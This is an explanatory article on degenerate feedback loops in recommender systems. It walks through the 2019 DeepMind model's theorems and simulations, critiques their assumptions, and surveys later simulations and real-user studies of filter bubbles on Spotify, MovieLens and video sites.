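# Degenerate feedback loops in recommender systems

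## The 2019 model and what its theorems prove

A recommender system is a program that chooses which videos, news articles or products to show each user of a site. It learns from what users click, watch or buy, and what it shows them can in turn change what they want, creating a feedback loop. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls the loop degenerate when it carries a user's interests arbitrarily far from where they started. The five researchers, who worked at the AI company DeepMind in London, modeled the loop mathematically, proved conditions under which the drift happens, and used simulations to compare ways of slowing it.

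Suppose a user's interest in cooking videos is a number that starts at 0, where she clicks on half of the cooking videos she sees. Each click raises the number by 0.1, and each video she ignores lowers it by 0.1. Once she has clicked on ten more videos than she has ignored, her interest is 1, and she clicks 73% of the time on the S-shaped curve that Jiang and colleagues used to convert interest into clicks. At 3 she clicks 95% of the time, so her interest nearly always rises. If she ignores enough of the early videos, her interest can instead fall to −3, where she clicks on about one video in twenty and her interest drops almost every time she sees one. The site records her clicks and ranks cooking videos higher or lower for her, which determines how often she sees them and her interest changes again.

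### Where the terms come from

Researchers often treat a recommender as a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options, balancing those that have done well against those it has rarely tried. The name comes from slot machines. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024), each arm of the machine is an item or category, pulling the arm means showing it, and the payout is the user's response. In the textbook problem, an arm's average payout stays the same however often the player pulls it. The 2019 model drops that assumption because showing a user one cooking video changes the chance that they will click on the next cooking video.

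The popular names for the problem come from writing about politics and the internet. Eli Pariser, a journalist and activist, coined "filter bubble" in a 2011 book and defined it in an interview with The Marginalian (2011) as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, traces "echo chambers", meaning places where people encounter only information that supports their views, to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein (2001), in *Republic.com*, asked whether a "Daily Me", a news supply that each reader filters to taste, is good for democracy.

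Jiang and colleagues gave "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" technical meanings. They widened "echo chamber", which Sunstein had used for political opinions, to cover any item or category of items, and defined it as the change, up or down, that repeated exposure to an item causes in a user's interest. They narrowed "filter bubble" to the recommender's selection of limited content to show. These definitions let them study the user with the system fixed, and then vary the system with the user's psychology fixed. They wanted to separate the two because experiments had given conflicting results and an earlier study of film recommendations on MovieLens had left open whether interests degenerate by some natural tendency.

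The 2019 definitions of "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" leave out part of what the terms meant earlier. Pariser's filter bubble was already a loop. Dahlgren quotes him on the "you loop", in which a click brings more articles on a topic and those articles prime the reader to click again. The 2019 definitions split that loop and assign its psychological half to "echo chamber". Sunstein was concerned with like-minded people talking to one another, but the 2019 model has one user and no conversation.

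### The model and its two kinds of degeneracy

At each step t, the recommender uses an internal model of the user to pick a few items from its stock. The user has an interest μ(a) in every item a, which is large and positive if she likes it and large and negative if she dislikes it. She responds to the items she sees, typically by clicking or not clicking, and the system updates its internal model from the items and her response. Ordinary recommender research models only these steps. Jiang and colleagues also allow the items and her response to update μ, so her interests may change between steps t and t+1.

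Degeneracy concerns the distance between her interests now and her interests at the start:

‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ = √( Σ over items a of (μ(t)(a) − μ(0)(a))² )

Her interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, the limit superior of this distance is infinite. This means that, for any bound, the distance exceeds it infinitely often, though it may fall back below the bound in between. Her interests are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance tends to infinity, which means that, for any bound, the distance eventually stays above it.

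Both definitions measure drift, which can occur without a loss of variety. Suppose a user's interest in each of ten categories starts at 0. If her interest in every category rises to 10, she ends √(10 × 10²), or about 31.6, from where she started, but the variety of what she likes has not shrunk. A user who ends at 10 in one category and stays at 0 in the other nine has drifted only 10, about a third as far. A site can also narrow what a user sees without any drift, by showing the same five categories every day to someone whose tastes never change.

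Drift and narrowing can occur together. In a 2007 talk (transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Republic.com 2.0*, 2007), Sunstein described an experiment in which liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs each discussed climate change, same-sex civil unions and affirmative action among themselves. Afterwards, the views within each group were more extreme and more alike. But a proof about drift does not prove anything about narrowing. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026), for example, proves a theorem about the loss of differences between users, and finds that settings a company might deploy are far from collapse. This finding is not evidence against the 2019 theorems, because a population can keep all its differences while every member drifts to some extreme.

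### The linear case

The simplest version has one item, no randomness and a straight-line rule:

μ(t+1) = (1+k)μ(t) + b

The parameter k is how strongly current interest affects its next change, and b is a constant added at each step. If k is not zero, interest has one resting point, −b/k. Each step multiplies the gap between interest and that point by 1+k, so this factor determines how interest evolves. In the table, the user's interest starts at 1 and b = 0.2.

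| k | Resting point | After 1 step | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 | 1.30 | 2.83 | 5.78 | 350 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −1.5 | 0.13 | −0.30 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| −2.2 | 0.09 | −1.00 | −2.17 | 5.72 | 8,273 |

If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially when it starts above the resting point, −b/k, and falls just as fast when it starts below. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, either smoothly or after some overshooting. If k is below −2, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Jiang and colleagues class these widening swings as weak degeneracy, although the swings also meet the strong definition by their distance measure, since the distance from the start tends to infinity. If k is exactly −2, interest alternates between two values forever, and if k is exactly 0, it moves by b per step. Jiang and colleagues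 set these last two cases aside as coincidences that real users would not produce.

The linear model therefore has no general tendency to degenerate. For example, a user with k = −0.5 can watch cooking videos indefinitely and still like them only mildly.

### The two theorems

The general model adds randomness to how interest changes. Jiang and colleagues again show a single item at every time step, so the recommender plays no role. Interest follows μ(t+1) = μ(t) + f(μ(t), ξ(t)), where ξ(t) is fresh random noise and f can be almost any function. Here F(μ, x) is the probability that a step from μ is at most x, and f̄(μ) is the average step from μ.

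**Theorem 1 (weak degeneracy).** Suppose F is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, and there is a level μ° such that F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ° and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°. Then lim sup |μ(t)| = ∞ with probability 1.

In words, there is always a chance, possibly small, that interest rises when it is above some level and falls when it is below that level. This is enough to make interest eventually leave every bounded range. To see why, put the level at 0 and pick any range from −B to B. By continuity, there is a small number ε such that, from any point in the upper half of the range, the next step goes up by at least ε with probability at least ε, and likewise downwards in the lower half. About B/ε such steps in a row take interest out of the range. If n is that number of steps plus one, the run has probability at least εⁿ. This may be tiny, but a new attempt begins every n steps, and the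 chance that m attempts all fail is at most (1 − εⁿ)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows.

**Theorem 2 (strong degeneracy).** Suppose also that no step is larger than some constant c, and that there is an ε > 0 with f̄(μ) > ε for all sufficiently large μ and f̄(μ) < −ε for all sufficiently negative μ. Then, with probability 1, μ(t) tends to either +∞ or −∞.

The proof starts from Theorem 1, which guarantees that interest leaves the range from −B to B. Outside that range, the average step is outward by at least ε. The differences between the actual and average steps add up to a martingale, the running total of a fair game, whose average per step shrinks to zero. The outward drift therefore outweighs this noise in the long run, unless early random steps bring interest back into the range. If B is large enough, Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on martingales, shows that the chance of never returning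 is more than one half. After each return, interest leaves again with the same odds, so the probability that it keeps returning forever is zero.

Chance partly determines which extreme the user reaches. In the cooking example, the rule is the same for upward and downward changes, so a user who starts at 0 is as likely to end up extremely bored by cooking as obsessed with it. The theorem also doesn't give a time scale.

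### How much the theorems prove

Jiang and colleagues write that interest degenerates "under very mild conditions". This is true of Theorem 1, but the conditions are so mild that the theorem covers users whom nobody would describe as caught in a runaway loop.

A user whose interest halves at every step, plus some noise, follows μ(t+1) = 0.5μ(t) + ξ(t), where ξ(t) is a standard Gaussian. An interest of 4 falls on average to 2, then to 1. From 4, the chance that the next step goes up is only 2.3%, but Theorem 1 requires only that this chance be above zero, which it is at every level of interest, so the process is weakly degenerate. Yet its long-run distribution is a bell curve around 0 with variance 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 4/3, so the user spends about 95% of her time between −2.3 and 2.3. She eventually passes every bound because even a very unlikely streak of noise occurs over infinitely many steps.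 *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes* (Jung, 2012) gives the growth rate of the waiting time, which for this user is roughly exp(0.375B²) steps to get beyond ±B. This is about 12,000 steps for B = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for B = 10, or about 600 million years at one recommendation a second.

In the 2019 paper's simulations, a click changes a user's interest in an item by δ and a refusal changes it by −δ, where δ is drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Interest goes to plus or minus infinity only where δ is positive, although the authors state that Theorem 2 implies this for every item. Where δ is negative, Theorem 1 still applies but Theorem 2 does not, because a click lowers interest and a refusal raises it, so on average interest moves back toward the middle.

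The result therefore depends mainly on the extra assumption of Theorem 2, that strong interest keeps growing on average, and strong dislike keeps deepening, by at least a fixed amount per showing, however far each has already gone. The paper assumes this without measuring it. An appendix notes that a condition that would guarantee stable interests can almost never be verified in practice, because nobody knows the actual function. The condition that guarantees the runaway can almost never be verified either, for the same reason. Another theorem in the appendix does not require noise, but it also assumes reinforcement, since it supposes that interest rises exactly when it is above a threshold and that the threshold eventually moves no faster than interest does.

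Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, find the assumption implausible because nobody develops unbounded interest in one type of content. Part of this objection depends on the choice of scale. Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold on a bounded interest scale, say from 0 to 1, if degeneracy then means coming arbitrarily close to an endpoint. But on that scale the model predicts that a user's probability of clicking on cooking videos approaches 1 or 0. Curmei and colleagues doubt this prediction too, because they think a model that drives people to a single type of content with near certainty is unlikely to match real behaviour.

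Their alternative starts from mere exposure, the finding that people tend to like things more as they become familiar. Each showing moves the user's preference a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the item. On a single scale this is the linear case with k = −γ, so interest converges to the item's own position. Their models of conditioning and of adaptation, in which enjoyment returns to a baseline, also stay bounded. With the Gaussian noise they use in their simulations, however, Theorem 1 would class their mere-exposure user as weakly degenerate, another sign that the weak label means little.

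In the laboratory experiments that Curmei and colleagues review, more exposure sometimes increased liking and sometimes reduced it. In one experiment, each additional exposure to pictures of a fictitious product raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Both experiments used short sessions, and neither measured what happens at the far end of the scale after a thousand showings, where Theorem 2 needs its assumption to hold. Dean and colleagues list several models built on boredom. In one, satiation builds up with each showing and fades by a constant factor per step, so even an item shown at every step loses only a limited amount of its appeal.

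### What is left for the recommender to do

Jiang and colleagues conclude that if a user satisfies the conditions of Theorem 2, the recommender controls only how fast the user's interest reaches an extreme. Interest in an item moves only when the system shows it, so a site that shows cooking once a month instead of once a day takes thirty times as long to bring the user to an extreme, but still does. Showing each item only finitely often prevents this. With steps of at most 0.1 and a cap of 20 showings, interest in an item can never move by more than 2. A site with a fixed stock would run out of things to show under such a cap, so Jiang and colleagues propose a growing stock, together with exploration (showing items that the system does not currently rate highest), and test both on five simulated recommenders.

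Slowing the drift can still matter, because the theorem concerns infinitely many steps and a real user stops after finitely many. A thirtyfold delay may mean that she never gets near the extreme. Later work has also tried to limit drift. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who decide from their current opinions whether to consume what the system offers, and aims to limit how far those opinions move.

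One of the two main limitations Jiang and colleagues name is that nobody observes interest directly, so any practical study of degeneration needs a reliable proxy. Clicks are a poor proxy. Dahlgren gives the example of an atheist who visits a religious website to find counterarguments. Even with better click data, a rising click rate could mean either that the user's interest is growing or that it is unchanged and the system is getting better at guessing it. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* argues that evidence for a complete loop would need consistent measures of what people engage with, what they see and what they think.

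The model's second limitation is that it treats items, and users, as independent of one another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this contradicts collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the records of people with similar tastes. Dependence between items also matters for the proposed escape. A cap of 20 showings per video does not protect users if every new cooking video feeds the same interest in cooking. The cap would have to apply to the category, and a site can add new videos far more easily than new categories.

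## Simulations: which recommenders narrow interests, and whether exploration helps

Jiang and colleagues tested exploration and a growing stock of items on a simulated user. In the basic version, the site has 100 items and shows her five of them at each of 5,000 steps. Her interest μ in each item starts at a random value between −1 and 1. She clicks on each of the five independently, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). As described above, a click changes her interest in an item by δ, and a refusal changes it by −δ. Each item has its own fixed δ between −0.01 and 0.01.

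These numbers limit how far her interests can move. If the site shows an item at every step, her interest in it can change by up to 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. If the site picks at random, each item appears about 5,000 × 5/100 = 250 times, so her interest can change by about 2.5 at most. At an interest of 2.5 she clicks 92% of the time, and at 50 she clicks virtually every time.

Jiang and colleagues compared five systems, given here from the fastest drift to the slowest.

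| System | How it picks the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Has access to every δ and shows the items with the five largest |
| Oracle | Has access to the user's true interests and shows the five highest |
| Thompson sampling | Tallies clicks and refusals for each item, draws a plausible click rate at random from each tally, and shows the five highest draws |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Shows items that have never appeared, then ranks the rest by click rate plus a bonus that shrinks with each showing |
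| Random | Picks five at random |

No real site could run either oracle, because nobody observes μ or δ. Thompson sampling and UCB are bandit algorithms that work from clicks alone. UCB drifts more slowly because its bonus is large. After 5,000 steps, the bonus is about 1.6 for an item shown ten times and 0.32 for one shown 250 times. Click rates range from 0 to 1, so the item shown ten times ranks higher even if the user has never clicked on it.

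Under every system except Random, the set of items shown to the user soon shrank to five, the minimum for a screen with five slots. Her strongest interests also narrowed to five.

### Two checks on the set-up

Interest in an item runs away only if its δ is positive, although Jiang and colleagues state that it does so for every item. To see how strong the effect is, let p be the probability of a click. The expected change in interest from one showing is

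δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1) = δ·tanh(μ/2)

The term tanh(μ/2) has the same sign as μ, so showing an item tends to push interest away from zero if δ is positive and back towards it if δ is negative. For example, if δ = −0.01 and the user's interest in an item is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, each click lowers her interest, and the expected change per showing is −0.0046. Over a few hundred showings, her interest falls to around zero and then fluctuates there with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

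About half of the 100 items have a negative δ, so the runaway applies to only the other half. The simulation therefore includes many stable interests that the paper counts as degenerate. This error probably matters little for the ranking of the systems, because the Oracle and the bandits gradually drop the items with a negative δ in favour of ones that the user clicks on nearly every time. A more realistic δ might change sign with exposure. According to the psychological research that *Ex2Vec* (2023) reviews, liking rises with exposure up to a peak, after which repetition can bring satiation.

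The Optimal Oracle can fail to maximise total clicks, contrary to the claim that it maximises long-term engagement, because it picks items by δ and ignores whether the user likes them. Since δ is unrelated to her starting interest, that interest is below zero for about half of the Oracle's five items. Suppose it starts at −0.5 for an item with δ = 0.0095. She clicks on the item 38% of the time, so refusals outnumber clicks and her interest falls. After 5,000 showings, her interest is about −46 and she no longer clicks, but the Oracle keeps showing the item.

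The Optimal Oracle therefore ends up averaging about 2.5 clicks per step, while the ordinary Oracle gets close to five. Only one run in 32 would begin with all five of the Optimal Oracle's items above zero. The plots in the 2019 paper fit this account, since they show interests diverging in both directions under the Optimal Oracle. In this model, then, the system that changes the user fastest does not get the most clicks.

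### Noise, pool size and new items

One way to add exploration to the Oracle is to make it less accurate. Jiang and colleagues added a random number between −ε and ε to each interest before ranking the items, and tried values of ε from 0 to 10 over 20,000 steps. A little noise sped up the drift, but beyond that the drift slowed as the noise increased.

The speed-up happens because the exact Oracle can keep showing items whose interest grows slowly. Suppose five items start with interests near 0.95 and small positive δs of 0.001. They keep their places, so an item that starts at 0.5 with a δ of 0.01 never appears. With some noise, that item appears occasionally, gains up to ten times as much from each click, and eventually overtakes them. When the noise is large, many items share the showings and each one moves less. Noise of a fixed size also has less effect as the gaps between items grow.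 It can change the gap between two items by at most 2ε, so even at ε = 10 it cannot reverse a lead of more than 20, which a fast item can build in about 2,000 consecutive showings.

A larger fixed pool slowed degeneration under Random and the two bandits but sped it up under both oracles. With 10,000 items, UCB needs 2,000 steps to show each item once, so in 5,000 steps it can show each only two or three times. The Optimal Oracle speeds up degeneration because it has more items to choose from. In a pool of ten, its five items include some with a δ near zero, while in a pool of 100 all five usually have a δ above 0.008. Jiang and colleagues call a large pool a temporary solution because the bandits eventually finish exploring it.

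They then let the pool grow as 100 + 5t^η, where t is the step and η sets the growth rate. They measured the largest change in interest in any single item over 10,000 steps.

| η | Items at step 10,000 | Systems whose drift stopped, according to the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | None |
| 0.5 | 600 | Random, UCB |
| 1 | 50,100 | Random, UCB, Thompson sampling |

Both oracles kept drifting no matter how fast new items were added. New items only help if the system shows them, and with the ordinary Oracle, a new item starts with an interest between −1 and 1 and cannot displace one that has already reached 10.

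At η = 1, five new items arrive at each step, enough to fill the screen's five slots. UCB shows unseen items first, so it never repeats an item, and no interest can move by more than 0.01. The setup therefore guarantees that the remedy works in this case.

At η = 0.5, Random and UCB delay the drift beyond the end of the simulation but do not stop it. By step 10,000 the site has shown items 50,000 times from a pool of 600, an average of 83 times each, and this average keeps rising. Jiang and colleagues argue that if the pool grows more slowly than linearly, at least one item must be repeated endlessly. They also note a slight upward tilt in UCB's curve.

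Even a linearly growing pool does not fully stop the drift under Random. Each original item has a 1/(20 + t) chance of appearing at step t, so its expected number of showings is about 6 by step 10,000 and 11 by step one million, and it grows without limit. In theory the drift continues, although reaching 100 expected showings would take more than 10⁴⁴ steps. A guarantee against unlimited drift needs an explicit cap on showings as well as a growing pool.

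The paper doesn't report whether any of these remedies reduces clicks or usefulness, but the drawbacks of the most effective one follow from the set-up. If UCB shows every item once, the user's interest in each item she sees is still at its starting level, which averages zero, so she clicks on half of them. The Oracle gets nearly twice as many clicks. The user also never sees an item again, even if she liked it. If "items" are categories, as the paper allows, the site would need five new categories at every step.

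Milder exploration may do less harm, and the harm may depend on how well the system knows the user. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) used a language model to compare recommendation lists with and without exploration. For users with ten past interactions, the lists without exploration won 52% of comparisons in one setting and 62% in another. For users with 50, the lists with exploration won 73% and 61%. These results are a language model's predictions of what people would like, so they are weak evidence about real users.

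### Other assumptions about users

Besides a growing pool, occasional losses of interest that don't depend on the recommendations can also limit the drift. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, ran a similar simulation with δ only between 0 and 0.01, which removes the problem with negative values. Random fluctuations in the user's interest did not stop the drift, but giving her interest in an item a chance of resetting to a fresh starting value at each step limited it. With a 1% chance, she goes about 100 steps between resets and gains about 0.5 at most in that time, so average interest stays bounded even with a fixed pool. Like the user whose interest halves at every step, she is still weakly degenerate, but her interest does not drift away permanently.

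Users may also protect themselves by consuming less. In the simulations of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), passive users ended up with opinions that closely matched the recommendations. Users who steadily consumed less kept their original opinions, but in the long run they got no benefit from the site.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a bandit algorithm whose users' preferences move towards whatever it recommends, and found that systems that explore less can polarise preferences. This broadly agrees with the 2019 results, but not with the finding that a little noise speeds up drift.

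Consumption can narrow even when interests do not change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences who never consumed the same item twice. When they trained the recommender once, users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect then faded. When they retrained it at every step on choices it had already influenced, users' choices grew increasingly more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, without a matching gain in how much users benefited from the items. Users whose choices converged the most tended to lose the most benefit. Researchers who observe only what people consume therefore cannot distinguish this process from changing interests.

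Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, drop the 2019 model's assumption that items are unrelated. They study matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers, so that a click on one cooking video raises the predicted appeal of similar ones. They prove that the user's numbers grow in overall size at every step. In their simulations, the user's probability of liking each item moves towards 0 or 1.

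This result answers part of the objection to Theorem 2, because Kalimeris and colleagues assume that reinforcement fades as opinions become strong. But growth at every step can still level off, and they leave open how fast the growth is. The proof is also about the system's estimate of the user, which they assume is tied to her real preferences.

Reducing the share of problematic content in a catalogue does less to limit drift when other items resemble it. In one simulation, Kalimeris and colleagues cut such content from 1% of the items to 0.1%. The system still showed it more and more often to a user inclined to like it, and ordinary items with similar features led her to it. Updating the user's profile more slowly kept the recommendations more varied. The researchers could not change the update speed on Facebook's live system, where they instead tested reducing one kind of borderline video.

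### Two simulated years of shopping and music

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used Amazon purchases by 1,021 people, covering 1,448 items such as coffee, and the listening histories of 366 people on the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists. They trained eight recommenders on the early months of data, then simulated 24 monthly rounds, retraining the recommenders after each. The simulated users made as many choices each day as the real ones had.

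The main setting in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation is the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes an item from a list of 20 recommendations. They tested rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. When a user doesn't take a recommendation, she chooses from a set that is 40% generally popular items, 40% her own past favourites and 20% items new to her.

Barlacchi and colleagues measured the variety of each user's consumption with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if she consumed all her items equally often and approaches 1 if a few dominate. At the end of the two years, consumption on Last.fm was clearly more even at higher adoption rates. The effect was mild on Amazon, and consumption there was slightly less even with some recommenders at middle adoption rates. Over time, however, consumption became less even in both datasets at every adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the apparent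 gain in individual diversity is "illusory".

The results do not support that conclusion, because diversity also fell when the adoption rate was 0. At that rate, the users' own choice model runs without any influence from the recommender, as Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, an earlier version of the work. Comparing adoption rates at the same date isolates the recommender's effect, and in that comparison it mostly made individual consumption more even.

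Part of the fall probably comes from the choice model, which multiplies the pull of popular items by the user's own Gini coefficient. As a user's consumption becomes more uneven, popular items attract her more strongly, which can make her consumption more uneven still. The fall also occurs at an adoption rate of 1, where users never choose for themselves, so the choice model cannot be the whole explanation.

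The measure itself may account for some of the rest. Barlacchi and colleagues define it on a user's consumption history, and if that history accumulates over the simulation, the coefficient can rise without any change in habits. For example, a shopper might always have a 50% chance of buying coffee and a 1% chance of buying each of fifty other things. After ten purchases, she has bought most of the other things once or not at all, and her coefficient is about 0.3. After a thousand, it is nearly 0.6. The coefficient also ignores how many different items a user consumes, so a listener who alternates between two artists counts as perfectly even. For one recommender on Last.fm, SpectralCF, the researchers attribute the more even listening to users redistributing their plays among artists they already listened to.

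In a newer simulation, Yang, Sun and colleagues (*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, 2026) used a language model to play thousands of Amazon shoppers, each of whom had to pick one of five recommended items in each of 15 rounds. The variety of categories shown to each shopper fell in all but one combination of recommender, dataset and level of category detail. The size of this fall is hard to interpret because the simulation had no run without a recommender for comparison.

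The comparison between recommenders is more informative, because they all faced the same simulated shoppers. Variety generally fell less with generative recommenders, which produce a recommendation as a sequence of codes instead of scoring every item. Their results were mixed on how much different shoppers' lists overlapped. The two generative systems had the least overlap for office products, but one of them finished with the most overlap of the four recommenders for toys.

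Barlacchi and colleagues have stronger evidence about concentration across all users, because the adoption rate made a large difference to it. On Amazon, the Gini coefficient for total purchases per item rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption under SpectralCF. The overlap between users' purchases more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders. On Last.fm, both effects were small. ItemKNN, an item-based recommender, spread listening towards less popular artists, so the outcome depends on the algorithm as well as the market.

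The rise in collective concentration slowed over the 24 months, and Barlacchi and colleagues expect it to level off. This is consistent with the unbounded drift in the 2019 model, because the Gini coefficient used to measure concentration cannot exceed 1, whereas interest in the 2019 model has no maximum. In that model, the recommendations also stop narrowing once the same five items fill all five slots, but the user's interest in those items keeps growing.

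## What studies of real users have found

Jiang and colleagues could read their simulated user's interest μ directly at every step. Researchers studying real users can only record what a site shows them, what they consume, or what they say they like or believe. Survey answers come closest to μ, but sites rarely collect them, so most long-running studies rely on records of consumption.

An example from Dean and colleagues shows how much those records can leave out. A viewer's watch time is the quality of the video multiplied by her attention span. Her next attention span is half the current one plus the quality of the video she just watched. With videos of quality 1, her attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality drops to 0.5, her watch time immediately halves to 1, then falls gradually to 0.5 as her attention span shrinks. The site's log contains one continuous decline, although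 the first part comes from worse videos and the rest from her shrinking attention span.

### Records of films, music and short videos

Jiang and colleagues took up the question studied in *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), which followed users of the film recommendation site MovieLens over time. The study measured how similar their films were, using tags that users had attached to the films. According to Nguyen's (2014) summary, the team discarded each user's first 15 ratings and the following three months of ratings, then divided the rest into blocks of ten. Users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks formed one group, and users who never took any formed the other.

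Both the films MovieLens recommended and the films users rated became slightly less varied over time. But the variety of films rated fell less among users who followed recommendations than among those who ignored them. Nguyen calls narrowing "just the natural state of developing preferences". The comparison doesn't establish that recommendations slowed the narrowing, because users chose whether to follow them, and people who enjoy variety may be more willing to accept a suggestion.

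The 2019 model could explain why the choices of people who ignored the recommender narrowed, since in that model exposure changes interest no matter who picked the item. Other explanations also fit. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar reproduced the MovieLens pattern by simulating how users decide what to consume. Each simulated user chose increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations weakened this effect but made different users' choices more alike.

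In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed the listening of more than 100 million Spotify users over 28 days in July 2019. They measured how varied each user's listening was by how closely her songs resembled her average song. They compared the songs users sought out themselves with "programmed" listening, which came from radio stations, personalised playlists and editors' playlists. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less varied. Users whose listening had become more varied over the previous year had also moved away from programmed listening.

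Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. Researchers cannot tell from logs whether this is so, because narrower listening, like a rising click rate, may mean that a user's interests have changed or only that the site has got better at guessing them. The user may also have moved the rest of their listening to another service. Researchers can separate these explanations only by varying what the site shows independently of what the user did.

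The Spotify study also tracked listeners' variety scores from July 2018 and found that their correlation with the original scores was 0.72 after one month and 0.56 after a year. If the one-month figure is below 1 only because a month of listening is a noisy sample, the underlying correlation over the year is about 0.56/0.72, or 0.78. Anderson and colleagues conclude that musical diversity is an inherent trait.

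This is evidence against rapid, chaotic change in how varied people's listening is, but it is weak evidence about drift. The correlation would be just as high if every listener had narrowed by the same amount. A listener who moved from folk to metal could keep the same score, even though her interests would have changed a lot by the 2019 distance measure. The comparison also includes only people who were still listening at both dates, and the narrowest listeners were the most likely to leave. Among the least active subscribers, the narrowest listeners left at a rate 30 percentage points above the global average, compared with 5 points above it for the most varied listeners.

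Newer logs from a short-video service have the same weakness and cover a much shorter period. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) compares the share of video categories each user interacted with to the median user's share. By this measure, consumption over seven days stayed stable for people who watched at least three videos a day and became narrower for those who watched fewer. Someone who watches two videos a day can reach only a few categories, so the difference may reflect how much people watch.

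An audit with automated accounts can keep the user's tastes fixed. In *PersonaAct* (2026), programs with assigned personas opened new accounts on the Chinese video site Bilibili. As they used the site, the number of categories in each run of 50 recommended videos fell. This is evidence of a filter bubble in the 2019 sense, a change in what the system selects. It is weak evidence of harm, because a site has no data on a new user and has to start with broad recommendations, which would narrow as it collected data even if the user's tastes never changed.

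### Two weeks of podcasts

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues) reports a randomised experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen offered each of them ten podcasts. One group got podcasts chosen by a model that used their music listening, and the other got the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

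Holtz and colleagues found that personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 29%. They measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all the listening falls in one category and rises as it spreads out. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. That group included people who listened only because of personalisation, but the estimate for people who would have listened either way was almost the same, at 11.3%. Different listeners' choices also became less alike. If non-listeners are counted as having zero entropy, average entropy rose by 21%, because personalisation led more people to listen.

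Listeners in the personalised group also chose slightly less varied podcasts in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. Holtz and colleagues read this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. But in the eleven weeks after the experiment, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared.

In the 2019 model, a user's interest in an item stays the same when the system stops showing it. The fading suggests either that the podcasts never changed people's interests or that such changes wear off, as in Khritankov and Pilkevich's simulation with resets. Spotify's home screen also showed podcasts more at some times than others during those weeks, which makes the rate of fading hard to estimate.

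Spotify computed both sets of recommendations before the experiment and did not update them, so users' responses did not affect what they saw next. The experiment therefore measured how personalisation affects consumption, but not whether a feedback loop amplifies that effect over repeated rounds of learning.

### Twenty-three minutes of political video

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used recommendations that responded to what each user watched, and also surveyed users' opinions. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people in the United States. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. A "slanted" system offered three videos on the same side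 as the one just watched and one on the other side. A "balanced" system offered two of each. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again immediately after it. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

The slanted lists changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced lists, and liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 points more often than liberals with balanced lists. Picking at random from the lists would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the lists could account for the change even if people's tastes stayed the same.

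Participants' attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most differences between the slanted and balanced systems were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. The fourth experiment assigned people a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or did not, and the escalation had no detectable effect.

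Liu and colleagues argue that 23 minutes of exposure is a fair test, because persuasion experiments often find effects after a minute or two. Their opening videos shifted moderates' opinions in some conditions. The study is good evidence against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly change what most people think about familiar issues.

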